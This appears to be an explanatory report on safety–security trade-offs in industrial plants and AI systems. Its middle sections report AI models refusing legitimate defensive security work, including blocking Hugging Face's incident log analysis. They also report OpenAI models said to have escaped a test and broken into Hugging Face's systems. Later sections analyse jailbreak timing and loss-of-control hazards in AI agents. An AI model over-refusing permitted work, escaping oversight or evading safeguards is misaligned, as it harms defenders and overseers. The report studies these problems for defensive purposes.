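Records of attacks are also less complete than records of accidents. Most accidents are obvious when they happen, but a break-in can go on for months without visible signs. At the Saudi refinery, even a visible shutdown was recorded as a fault rather than an attack.

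Safety engineers and security specialists also share evidence differently. Safety engineers publish accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. If one plant reports that a certain valve sticks, other plants can check theirs, and the report doesn't make the valve any more likely to stick. Reporting a security weakness in a controller helps other plants in the same way, but it can also help attackers. Security specialists therefore often limit who receives such information and when.

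Laws and budgets also keep the fields apart. UK law requires a plant's owner to reduce safety risks as low as reasonably practicable. Operators of essential services must take security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", and within the law much depends on how much risk the organisation will accept. Menon and Vidalis also write that security rules do not explicitly require proportionality, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. In their chapter *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security*, Bieder and Pettersen Gould add that managing both involves power relations between professionals as well as technical choices.

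Regulators can't assume that safety rules will cover security, or vice versa. The US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device makers to manage risk, but it still had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress legislated on the subject in 2022. Qi and colleagues think that American liability law may also treat safety and security failures differently. A company that released a model without guardrails could be liable for the harm the model caused. If users deliberately broke through guardrails that followed best practice, a court might find that the company had not caused the harm. If so, companies would have a stronger legal reason to install guardrails than to make them hard to break.

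### Refusals that turn away defenders

Security specialists need to study attacks to stop them, so their requests can look just like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse these specialists. They examined the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work.

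The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was highest for some of the most useful tasks.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning, which seems too strong, because students who use "exploit" are often asking for something different. The refusals also depended on more than keywords. A classifier that used only the keywords and claims of permission scored 0.57 at predicting refusals, where 0.5 is chance, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83.

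The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that claimed permission and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time. Models have good reason to ignore a claim of permission, because attackers can easily lie, but less reason to count it against honest people. They may have learned to count it against them from jailbreaks that begin with "I am a security researcher".

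These measurements show real harm, but they have limits. The models date from 2024, and the count of refusals includes deflections and vague advice. The study also didn't measure how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped, so it covers only one side of the trade-off illustrated by the door. The comparison with the door is also inexact. Developers train models to refuse partly to prevent misuse, and the refusals harm other people's security, so the conflict here is between two kinds of security.

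Newer models have caused the same problem during a real break-in. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and the intruder as a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

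The student competition had produced no refusals for log analysis, which shows that a category like "log analysis" can hide the details that trigger a filter. Hugging Face still finished in hours what would usually take days. It says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises other companies to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group, goes further in *The safety penalty* and argues that refusals slow defenders but not attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. He offers no measurements, and the claim about attackers is a little too strong. Attackers who settle for an open model get one that is several months behind closed models, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's comparison on cyber tasks. The argument gets stronger as that gap closes.

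### Can attackers provoke a refusal?

An attacker who knows that a filter reacts to alarming text might try to trigger it deliberately, and defenders would then lose their AI tools when they most needed them. The risk is greater when the defender is an AI agent. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent may fail silently and report the job as done.

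So far this is an argument that these cases haven't tested. The students' requests were honest, and nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the intruder wrote its commands to trigger a filter. Qi and colleagues report that attackers have used prompt injection to make models ignore their real tasks, which also denies people a service but doesn't rely on a safeguard. The Hugging Face case shows that ordinary traces of an attack can be enough to make a safeguard block a defender, so someone trying to cause this deliberately would not need to be very clever.

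### How much should a filter block?

A filter faces a choice like the shopkeeper's. Suppose that a share p of the people who send a certain request are malicious. Answering one of them causes an average harm H, and refusing an honest person costs C. Blocking the request is better on average if

pH > (1 − p)C.

If one sender in 500 is malicious, H is $100,000 and C is $100, the expected harm from answering is $200 and the expected cost of refusing is about $100, so the filter should block the request. If the honest senders are in the middle of an attack and a refusal costs them $10,000, the filter should let the request through. The formula can also account for Bianco's point about open models. If nine in ten attackers would get the answer elsewhere, refusing prevents only a tenth of the harm, so the $200 drops to $20. A filter that receives only the text of the request can't distinguish these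 cases.

Anthropic describes a similar choice in terms of a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A wider band blocks more honest users but gives more confidence that nothing harmful gets through. The company made the band wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. It expected many false alarms in biology, which would send honest users' questions to a less capable model. Anthropic defended this by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, which corresponds to an H large enough to justify blocking even when p is tiny.

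A better classifier can reduce the conflict by blocking fewer harmless requests without letting more harmful ones through. Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says that the safeguards are as strong as before. That claim is harder to check from outside than the drop in blocking, but if it is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

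Developers have also eased the conflict between safety and security by giving users different levels of access based on who they are. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access with fewer blocks for security professionals who pass a check. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme with "Blue" and "Red" tiers.

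This lowers p. Perhaps one in 50,000 people who have passed a check is malicious, which reduces the left side of the formula from $200 to $2. Like the cockpit door, however, the design does little against an attacker who is already on the trusted side, whether through a stolen account or a real job at a security company. It also doesn't help a company that discovers a break-in before anyone there has applied. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays industry complaints that even verified researchers can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. These are anecdotes, and neither company's announcement gives a rate of refusal or misuse among verified users.

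### Secrecy and openness

When a developer publishes how well a safeguard works, customers and regulators can check the claim, but attackers may also learn where the safeguard is weak. For example, FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of breaking each model help buyers choose a more secure model, but they also help criminals decide which model to attack first.

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Fable 5. It first hid the safeguards that caught requests about developing advanced language models, so users weren't told when a request triggered one. Willison, a programmer who blogs about the field, quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false alarms. Anthropic then called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. The company's reasons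 for both decisions are plausible, but its explanation gave no figures for how much easier attacks became or how many honest users the secrecy had misled.

The choice is harder to reverse when a developer publishes a model's weights. Much of what researchers know about the first few tokens of a refusal, or the directions inside a model that control refusal, comes from open models. Those studies led to better training methods, but they needed the same access that lets anyone remove the safeguards. Hugging Face's defenders also benefited from an open model. Researchers have measured how easily retraining removes a model's safe behaviour, as well as improvements that came from studying open weights. Nobody can yet compare the two effects directly, so whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is still disputed.

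### Measures that help with both

Training a model against attacks can reduce its ordinary performance. Qi and colleagues cite studies of image classifiers in which adversarial training improved worst-case performance but lowered accuracy on normal images. They also cite a study that found a trade-off between resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes in the images. These conflicts aren't universal, since the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained mostly kept or improved their ordinary accuracy.

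The best measured case of safety and security reinforcing each other in language models is the training objective from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which protects the first few tokens of an answer. It sharply reduced harmful answers both after deliberately harmful fine-tuning and after harmless training on conversation summaries, so a developer can use it without knowing what a customer intends.

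Watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or pictures as the work of AI, help readers when nobody is trying to hide where something came from. But Qi and colleagues explain that a determined attacker can remove them, at least from text, by paraphrasing it. A government that adopts watermarks may reduce confusion, but it shouldn't expect them to stop a disinformation campaign.

Limits on what a model can do are a simpler case of safety and security reinforcing each other, because they prevent honest mistakes as well as attacks. An assistant that can't send email can't email private files to an attacker or an invoice to the wrong customer. If it must ask before deleting files, the user has a chance to catch a misunderstanding as well as a planted instruction.

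## How do engineers analyse accidents and attacks together?

A safety engineer who studies accidents and a security specialist who studies attacks can both miss a danger that arises only when a fault and an attack coincide, such as an intrusion at a plant whose relief valve happens to be stuck. Researchers have therefore developed methods for analysing the two together. Most of these methods involve drawing a tree of causes, multiplying the chances that successive layers of protection fail, or examining how people and machines control the plant.

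The reaction vessel described earlier, with its control system, alarm, safety instrumented system and relief valve, is a good test case for all of these. The event to prevent is the vessel bursting.

### Drawing a tree of causes

A fault tree for the vessel has the burst at the top and an AND-gate beneath it, because four things must all go wrong: the pressure climbs too high, nobody responds to the alarm, the safety system doesn't cut off the feed, and the relief valve stays shut. Each of these has an OR-gate beneath it. The safety system fails, for example, if its sensor drifts, its controller stops or its valve sticks. The engineer keeps dividing until every branch ends in a leaf, which is a failure with a known rate.

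To include attacks, the engineer adds branches under the OR-gates. "An intruder alters the safety program" goes beside the drifting sensor and the sticking valve as another way the safety system can fail. This event needs its own AND-gate, because the intruder must both reach the safety network and find the controller's key switch in the wrong position, as happened at the Saudi refinery. If the same intruder can also disturb the pressure and silence the alarm, "reaches the control network" appears under three of the four main branches. The relief valve is purely mechanical, so it gets no such branch, although someone inside the plant could still tamper with it by hand.

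*Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this procedure called the FACT graph. Its developers tried it on an over-pressurised vessel. They began with the fault tree and attached the safety measures that guard against each failure. Then they joined attack trees to the failures an attacker could cause, and attached the security measures. According to *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), such a graph helps engineers notice missing, duplicated or inconsistent measures. On this vessel, it might show that a single firewall guards three of the four branches.

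Engineers also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of leaves that cause the top event. For this vessel, every cut set without an attack contains four separate failures, but a successful intrusion and a stuck relief valve are together enough to cause the top event. One method gives each failure a probability and each attack a rating such as low, medium or high, so a cut set that contains both failures and attacks gets a probability and a rating. Its developers argued that an attack is very unlikely to do harm if it works only alongside several rare, independent failures. Kolb and colleagues reply that this is true of any event. The argument also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when those failures have happened.

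### Order, time and cost

A plain tree doesn't record the order of events, which matters to an intruder. If the intruder disturbs the pressure while the safety system still works, the system will shut the plant down and reveal the attack, so the intruder has to disable the safety system first.

Kumar and Stoelinga introduced attack-fault trees in 2017. These include an AND-gate whose branches must succeed in a fixed sequence, and a gate that makes several parts fail as soon as something they all depend on fails. The engineer also writes a profile of the attacker's skills and resources. Software can then simulate the tree many times and estimate how long an attack would take, what it would cost and how likely it is to succeed within a given budget.

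Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes (BDMPs) account for time by turning each leaf into a small model that moves between modes at random. For example, a pump is working or failed, and staff can repair it. An attack step is idle, under way or successful. The engineer also adds triggers, which keep a leaf idle until another event has happened. In the vessel's model, a trigger would keep "disturb the pressure" idle until "disable the safety system" had succeeded. The results include the average time an attack takes and the most likely sequences of events. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* applies the method to a pipeline and to a simpler case in which safety and security requirements conflict.

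Suppose an intruder needs 30 days on average to disable the safety system, and staff need 10 days on average to notice the intrusion. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the usual choice in these models, the intruder finishes first with probability

(1/30) / (1/30 + 1/10) = 0.25.

If better monitoring lets staff notice in five days on average, this falls to one in seven. The exponential distribution is convenient but doubtful here, because real attackers learn as they go, while the distribution implies that an intruder who has worked for 60 days is no closer to success than one who started this morning.

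### An attacker who waits

Some attackers can also watch for accidents and exploit them. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives a small example of how much this helps. A system has two components, and losing either one shuts it down. Each component has a fault with probability 0.5. The attacker can disable a component only if it already has a fault, and must spend 10 units on each component attacked.

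| What the attacker does | Highest cost | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks one component without seeing faults | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attacks both without seeing faults | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Looks for faults, then attacks one faulty component | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

An attacker who sees the faults before choosing an attack needs half the budget for a 75% chance of success. There is usually no single best attack, because spending more can buy a better chance. Engineers therefore look for the set of best available trade-offs, called a Pareto front. Even in this tiny system, an attacker who can see the faults has 256 possible strategies, because there are four patterns of faults and four choices of attack for each. The paper's main contribution is a fast algorithm that finds the best strategies without the large simulation models that earlier methods needed.

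An intruder who attacks the vessel on a random day may find the relief valve stuck one time in a hundred. But an intruder who has read the maintenance schedule could wait until staff isolate the valve for inspection and succeed almost every time. A plant can guard against this by keeping a spare valve in service or shutting down the reaction during the inspection.

### Building the trees automatically

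The attack-fault tree of a realistic system has too many leaves to draw and update reliably by hand. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents programs that automate part of this work. Engineers supply a fault tree and a description of the system's hardware, software and data flows. The programs look up known weaknesses in those components, build attack branches from them and attach these to the fault tree. If the system changes while it is running, the programs can generate a new tree.

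The test system was a drone that might fly into a person, either because a rotor breaks or because an attacker floods its control network with messages. Experts at a workshop judged the approach relevant and usable, and the programs ran fast enough for use during operation. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the trees were complete. A tree built from catalogues of known weaknesses will miss any weakness that nobody has published. The approach also covers only attacks that lead to a failure, so it would leave out an attacker who only copied the drone's flight data.

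### Multiplying the layers

Engineers often use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. Leave the relief valve aside for now, and suppose that the vessel's pressure climbs dangerously 0.1 times a year, that the alarm and operator fail to stop it 1 time in 10, and that the safety system fails 1 time in 100. The expected rate of bursts is

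0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose that, 0.01 times a year, an attack raises the pressure and disables both the alarm and the safety system. Neither layer reduces the danger from such an attack, so the engineer must add its whole rate:

0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 a year.

That is about one burst in 99 years. The attack happens only a tenth as often as an ordinary upset, but the vessel is now about a hundred times as likely to burst.

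An attacker cannot reach the relief valve through any network. If the valve fails 1 time in 100, whether an accident or an attacker raised the pressure, the total falls to 0.0101 × 0.01 = 0.000101 a year. The table compares this with two other improvements.

| Design | Bursts a year from accidents | Bursts a year from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and safety system | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
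| Safety system 100 times as reliable | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.010001 |
| Successful attacks 100 times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Relief valve added | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |

A safety engineer who ignored attacks would rate the relief valve and the more reliable safety system as equally good, since each cuts the accident rate a hundredfold. When attacks are included, the valve still cuts the overall risk a hundredfold, but the more reliable safety system barely reduces it.

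### Cyber LOPA

The vessel calculation assumes that every attack defeats both electronic layers. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) allows for attacks that defeat only one. Even when a plant's control and safety systems are separate, they often exchange data over a network. An attacker may therefore reach the safety system either directly or by breaking into the control system first.

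Tantawy and colleagues tried the method on a simulated chemical reactor with real control equipment at Qatar University. To keep the risk of an overflow acceptable, the probability p that the safety system fails by accident when needed must satisfy

p ≤ (1 − 148.68a − 7.6b(1 − a)) / (117(1 − a) − 7.6b(1 − a)).

Here, *a* is the probability that a direct attack disables the safety system, and *b* is the probability that an attacker who controls the control system can cross the link. The other numbers come from estimated rates of equipment faults, human errors and attacks on the control system.

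An ordinary LOPA, which doesn't account for attacks, allows the safety system to fail 1 time in 113. With a at 0.3% and b at 4.26%, the limit tightens to about 1 in 500. Both limits fall within safety integrity level 2, so the level alone would not show the difference. But a safety system that barely met the old limit would fail more than four times as often as the new limit allows.

If a rises above about 0.67%, the top of the fraction becomes negative, even with a perfectly secure link. Successful attacks alone then exceed the acceptable risk, so no safety system can be reliable enough. Small errors in a matter more near this limit, where a change of 0.1 percentage points alters the required reliability by about 80%, compared with about 15% when a is small.

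Engineers who use the method have to go back and forth between reliability and security. In the worked example, a proposed design made the link harder to cross but made a direct attack slightly more likely to succeed. The design's safety system failed 1 time in 600, which met the earlier limit of 1 in 500 but not the new limit of 1 in 643. The designers had to make either the hardware more reliable or the attack harder.

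Other methods extend the idea of layers to consequences and costs. A bow-tie diagram places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with protective barriers between them. One variant attaches attack trees to the causes and gives each cut set two likelihood levels, one for safety and one for security. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies bow-tie diagrams to hydropower. *Probabilistic evaluation of integrated safety–security protection plans for process facilities* compares the cost of barriers such as fireproofing and video motion detection with the damage they would prevent.

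### Looking for unsafe control

An accident can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such accidents by studying how people and machines control a process. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes its four steps.

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a destroyed vessel. They identify the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as pressure above the vessel's limit, and turn each hazard into a constraint. In this case, the pressure must stay below the limit.
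2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what information comes back. The vessel's operator sets a target pressure, the control system moves the valves, and sensors report the result. The safety system can cut off the feed. Maintenance staff can bypass the safety system, so they belong in the drawing too.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to take it, take it when it causes danger, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. An operator might, for example, reopen the feed before the vessel has cooled.
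4. They ask why this might happen. The operator may be looking at a pressure reading from ten minutes ago because the display updates slowly.

In this last scenario nothing has broken, so a fault tree made only of component failures could easily miss it.

With STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson proposed in 2013, engineers use the same steps to look for vulnerabilities, including ones that somebody could exploit deliberately. For example, an intruder might have frozen the operator's display. If the display is only slow, engineers could show the age of each reading and lock the feed valve until a fresh one arrives. This may not stop an intruder, who might be able to forge a reading's time as well as its pressure, just as Eve can attach a new checksum to an altered message.

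Yu and colleagues compare STPA-Sec to strengthening a castle's walls without worrying about who the enemy is. Engineers using it don't need to estimate the probability of an attack, and closing one weakness may stop several attacks, including some nobody has thought of. But they still need a threat model to decide how strong the defences should be.

STPA-SafeSec, introduced in 2017, treats safety and security constraints equally and adds a drawing of the actual equipment. The control structure shows the pressure reading as an arrow from the vessel to the operator, while the equipment drawing might show it passing through a sensor, a network switch and a server that the office also uses. If the alarm and the safety system depend on the same switch, their failures are not independent, so engineers should not multiply the probabilities of the two failures.

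A 2023 extension adds a program that searches for contradictions between safety and security requirements, such as a password rule that slows an operator in an emergency. Sun and colleagues note that its developers evaluated it only on a model of one chemical plant and didn't compare it with other methods.

### Worksheets

Some methods for analysing accidents and attacks together need only a meeting and a table to fill in. In an ordinary hazard and operability study, or HazOp, a team asks what would happen if each pipe in a plant had more flow than intended, less flow or none. A reverse HazOp starts from an accident, such as a burst vessel, and works back to the settings an intruder would have to change to cause it.

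In Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA), engineers list each component's failures and threats in the same table and multiply the severity of each by its likelihood. To score an attack's likelihood, they add ratings for the attacker's motivation and capabilities and for how reachable and unusual the system is. In SAHARA, a method from the car industry, engineers rate each threat by the resources and knowledge it requires and by how critical it is. They then submit the threats that could violate a safety goal for further safety analysis.

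These methods are easy to add to existing work because most plants already keep similar tables. But each row usually describes only one component, so a team can easily overlook an attack that defeats several layers at once.

### Do the methods work?

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that they mostly merged existing tools. None had introduced new constructs for the interaction between safety and security. Five could represent all four kinds of interaction described earlier, from dependency to antagonism, but sometimes only with a workaround. For instance, attack-fault trees have no NOT-gate, so an engineer modelling a door that is either locked or unlocked has to set one event's probability to zero whenever the other occurs.

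This criticism may be a little harsh, since a NOT-gate is enough to express the basic conflict over the door. New constructs might be useful on large systems, but the survey found no large case studies that combine safety and security. The biggest attack-fault tree had 24 gates, and the main BDMP example had 19. Our vessel, with only one alarm and one relief valve, would need about six. Each field has large case studies of its own, so the lack of joint ones is a real gap.

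The survey covers work up to 2020 and also reports that nobody had studied trade-offs properly. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's algorithm, which he tested on an oil pipeline example from earlier work, partly fills this gap. But it calculates the attacker's trade-off between cost and success, not the plant owner's trade-off between an easier escape route and a stronger lock.

Sun and colleagues reviewed 19 methods for analysing safety and security together. They rated 15 as relying on the analysts' subjective experience alone, so two competent teams might reach different results. The only method that relied entirely on a stored knowledge base can generate scenarios automatically, but it can't identify a kind of risk missing from its records. Six of the 19 methods dealt with conflicts between safety and security, and the review says that three of those six are only claimed to help. Only three of the 19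 could reassess risks while a plant was running.

According to Yu and colleagues, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found in 2016 that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on deliberate causes and ignores data exchanges that don't directly affect control. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen also found that it can miss essential security problems, and recommended combining it with a model of how data flows. For example, an intruder who copied the vessel's secret recipe wouldn't change the pressure, so an analysis of pressure control might never consider the theft. Yu and colleagues responded with a version based on data flows. When they tried both versions on a digital car key, theirs found more problems with information.

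Few controlled experiments compare these methods. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the worksheet method from which FMVEA developed. Twenty-one students worked in three teams of seven. Every team used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

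| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

STPA took longest but found the most requirements per minute. The evidence is thin, since there were only three team results for each method. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests they measure how much each team wrote down rather than how much of the real danger it found. The experiment covered only safety, so it can't show whether adding attacks to STPA works well.

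The available comparisons of joint methods are mostly single case studies. When Wei and Madnick analysed wireless software updates for cars, they found more hazards with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, a method that uses diagrams of normal use and misuse. CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. Sun and colleagues also cite a study in which STPA-based methods and UFoI-E, a method that traces uncontrolled flows of energy and information, gave similarly complete results for similar effort. These studies compared lists of problems and didn't measure whether plants that used a joint method later had fewer accidents or break-ins.

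### What is the probability of an attack?

Engineers have failure rates for valves, but attacks that cause physical harm are much rarer than valve failures and differ from one another. Chockalingam and colleagues mention an attack in Lodz, Poland, that derailed four trams and injured 12 people, but engineers at a chemical plant can't use it to make a useful estimate of how many attacks to expect each year.

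Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed data on attack probabilities. They based their figures on penetration testing and a public database of weaknesses. They think that a company can estimate the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each network and their working hours, but that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of outside attacks.

Pekaric and colleagues used a published score that predicts whether somebody will exploit a newly disclosed weakness within 12 months. The score is consistent and easy to automate, but it covers exploitation anywhere, not an attack on a particular drone or vessel. A weakness that criminals use against thousands of online shops may score highly even if nobody ever uses it against a chemical plant. Pekaric and colleagues left out attacker profiles because experts have to write them by hand and an inaccurate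 profile could create a false sense of security. The worry is reasonable, but without a profile the calculation gives the same result for an amateur as for an intelligence service.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, conclude that risk is too uncertain to express meaningfully as a single number. They would still use probabilities to test how sensitive a conclusion is to its assumptions.

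That works quite well for the vessel. Without the relief valve, attacks that succeed once in 10,000 years would cause as many bursts as accidents do. Few engineers could confidently say that successful attacks are rarer than that, so even if they can't agree on a rate, they have good reason to add a protection that attackers can't reach over a network.

Engineers can also calculate how often attacks could succeed before the risk became unacceptable. Suppose the owner accepts one burst in 1,000 years. Without the relief valve, attacks can succeed at most 0.0009 times a year, or about once in 1,100 years. With it, the limit is 0.0999 times a year, or about once in 10 years. Engineers can judge whether attacks succeed more than once a decade much more easily than they can estimate the exact rate. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) applies similar reasoning to larger trees. It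 leaves the time and cost of attack steps as unknowns and derives a formula that engineers can use with different assumptions.

### One analysis or two?

Johnson and Kelly argue that engineers shouldn't merge safety and security analyses. They wrote in 2019 that no unified method had been widely adopted, mainly because such methods don't account for how real projects work. Safety teams are often much larger than security teams, so the few security specialists can't attend every joint meeting. A combined risk score hides how uncertain the security part is. Several major security patches may also arrive before a team can finish repeating a joint analysis.

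Johnson and Kelly also reject complete separation. Teams that never talk discover their conflicts late, when changes are expensive, and a safety argument that ignores attacks deserves little confidence. In their Safety-Security Assurance Framework, each team keeps its own methods and experts but exchanges information at agreed points. Both teams present their arguments in the same form and link each security weakness to the hazards it could affect.

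Suppose the security team learns of a flaw in the vessel's safety controller. The links lead from that flaw to the claim that the safety system fails only 1 time in 100, and the safety team has to reconsider that claim without redoing the rest of its analysis. Under the division of labour in IEC TR 63069, safety engineers assume that the security measures work. The links would improve on this because the engineers would find out when the assumption no longer held.

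The framework is a sensible way to organise the work, but the paper only proposes it and doesn't report results from a project that used it. The framework also depends on somebody making the right links. If the alarm and the safety system share a network switch and neither team knows, nobody will add a link showing that one attack could disable both. Joint methods such as STPA-SafeSec are meant to uncover this kind of dependence.

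The two positions are closer than they seem. Cyber LOPA is a joint method, but it keeps largely separate safety and security processes, linked by a shared formula and a few numbers. Safety engineers pass on a list of hazards and the equipment involved in each. Security specialists return the probabilities of successful attacks, and the two groups repeat the exchange until the design meets its target.

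For the vessel, the teams could begin even more simply, by listing what each layer needs to work. A security specialist reading the list would notice that the alarm and the safety system rely on the same network. A safety engineer could point out that the relief valve needs only its spring.

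## What would a joint analysis of an AI agent contain?

Since 2025, several groups have applied plant engineers' methods to AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose actions and tools to carry them out. Most chose STPA, the search for unsafe control actions. One reason, given in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), is that an AI system may create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

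### What hazard analysis has found

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied a research agent of unknown trustworthiness inside an AI company. Mylius found organisational causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss, such as business pressure to delay a shutdown.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined a coding agent at an imaginary AI company pieced together from what real companies have published. They first checked whether the published safety plans name someone responsible for each control. The plans name someone who can widen an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it again. They then used STPA and found that an order to stop an agent could come too late, because a warning waits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide.

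A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The FRAM analysis suggested that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. It also showed that a company could replace the model overnight and keep the monitors it had tuned to the old one.

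A test of the model alone would not reveal these problems, because they lie in the organisation around it. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that the problems occur in practice. They also used a language model to suggest many of the scenarios, so the results are best treated as a list of possible problems for a company to check.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler agent, a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and tells the user's colleague why. This reveals private medical information, even though all three tools worked correctly and nobody attacked the system.

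The researchers derived rules for the tools from the losses that users and their colleagues would want to avoid. One rule forbids including an event's private details in an email to anyone not attending, unless the user agrees. A program outside the model would enforce the rules, so they would apply whether the model wrote a careless summary or followed a planted instruction. The researchers tested the design with software that searches every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. The test used a small mathematical model, not a working assistant, and the guarantee fails if someone labels private data as public.

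*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to a language-model tool that performs STPA. The resulting list of hazards included both an oversight (a model call that nobody logs) and an attack (a tampered system description that steers the analysis).

### Safety cases for safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case that address misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that protections keep attackers from using one it has.

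Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and record how long it takes. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a day, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. Then

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q),

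where p(t) is the attacker's chance of causing the harm after t days of work, with or without safeguards. The attacker gets the same chance of success, but later. The expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer compares this with the harm expected if it had never released the model.

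For example, suppose that an attacker with fewer than 300 answers has no chance of success, and one with 300 or more has a 10% chance. At ten requests a day, getting 300 answers takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 90. If half of all attackers would work for 30 days but only one in 20 would work for 90, the safeguards cut the expected harm tenfold.

We can use this calculation to interpret a figure such as the seven hours a government expert needed to jailbreak a leading model in 2025. Seven hours would add little to a project lasting months. Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who responded within one month would act in time.

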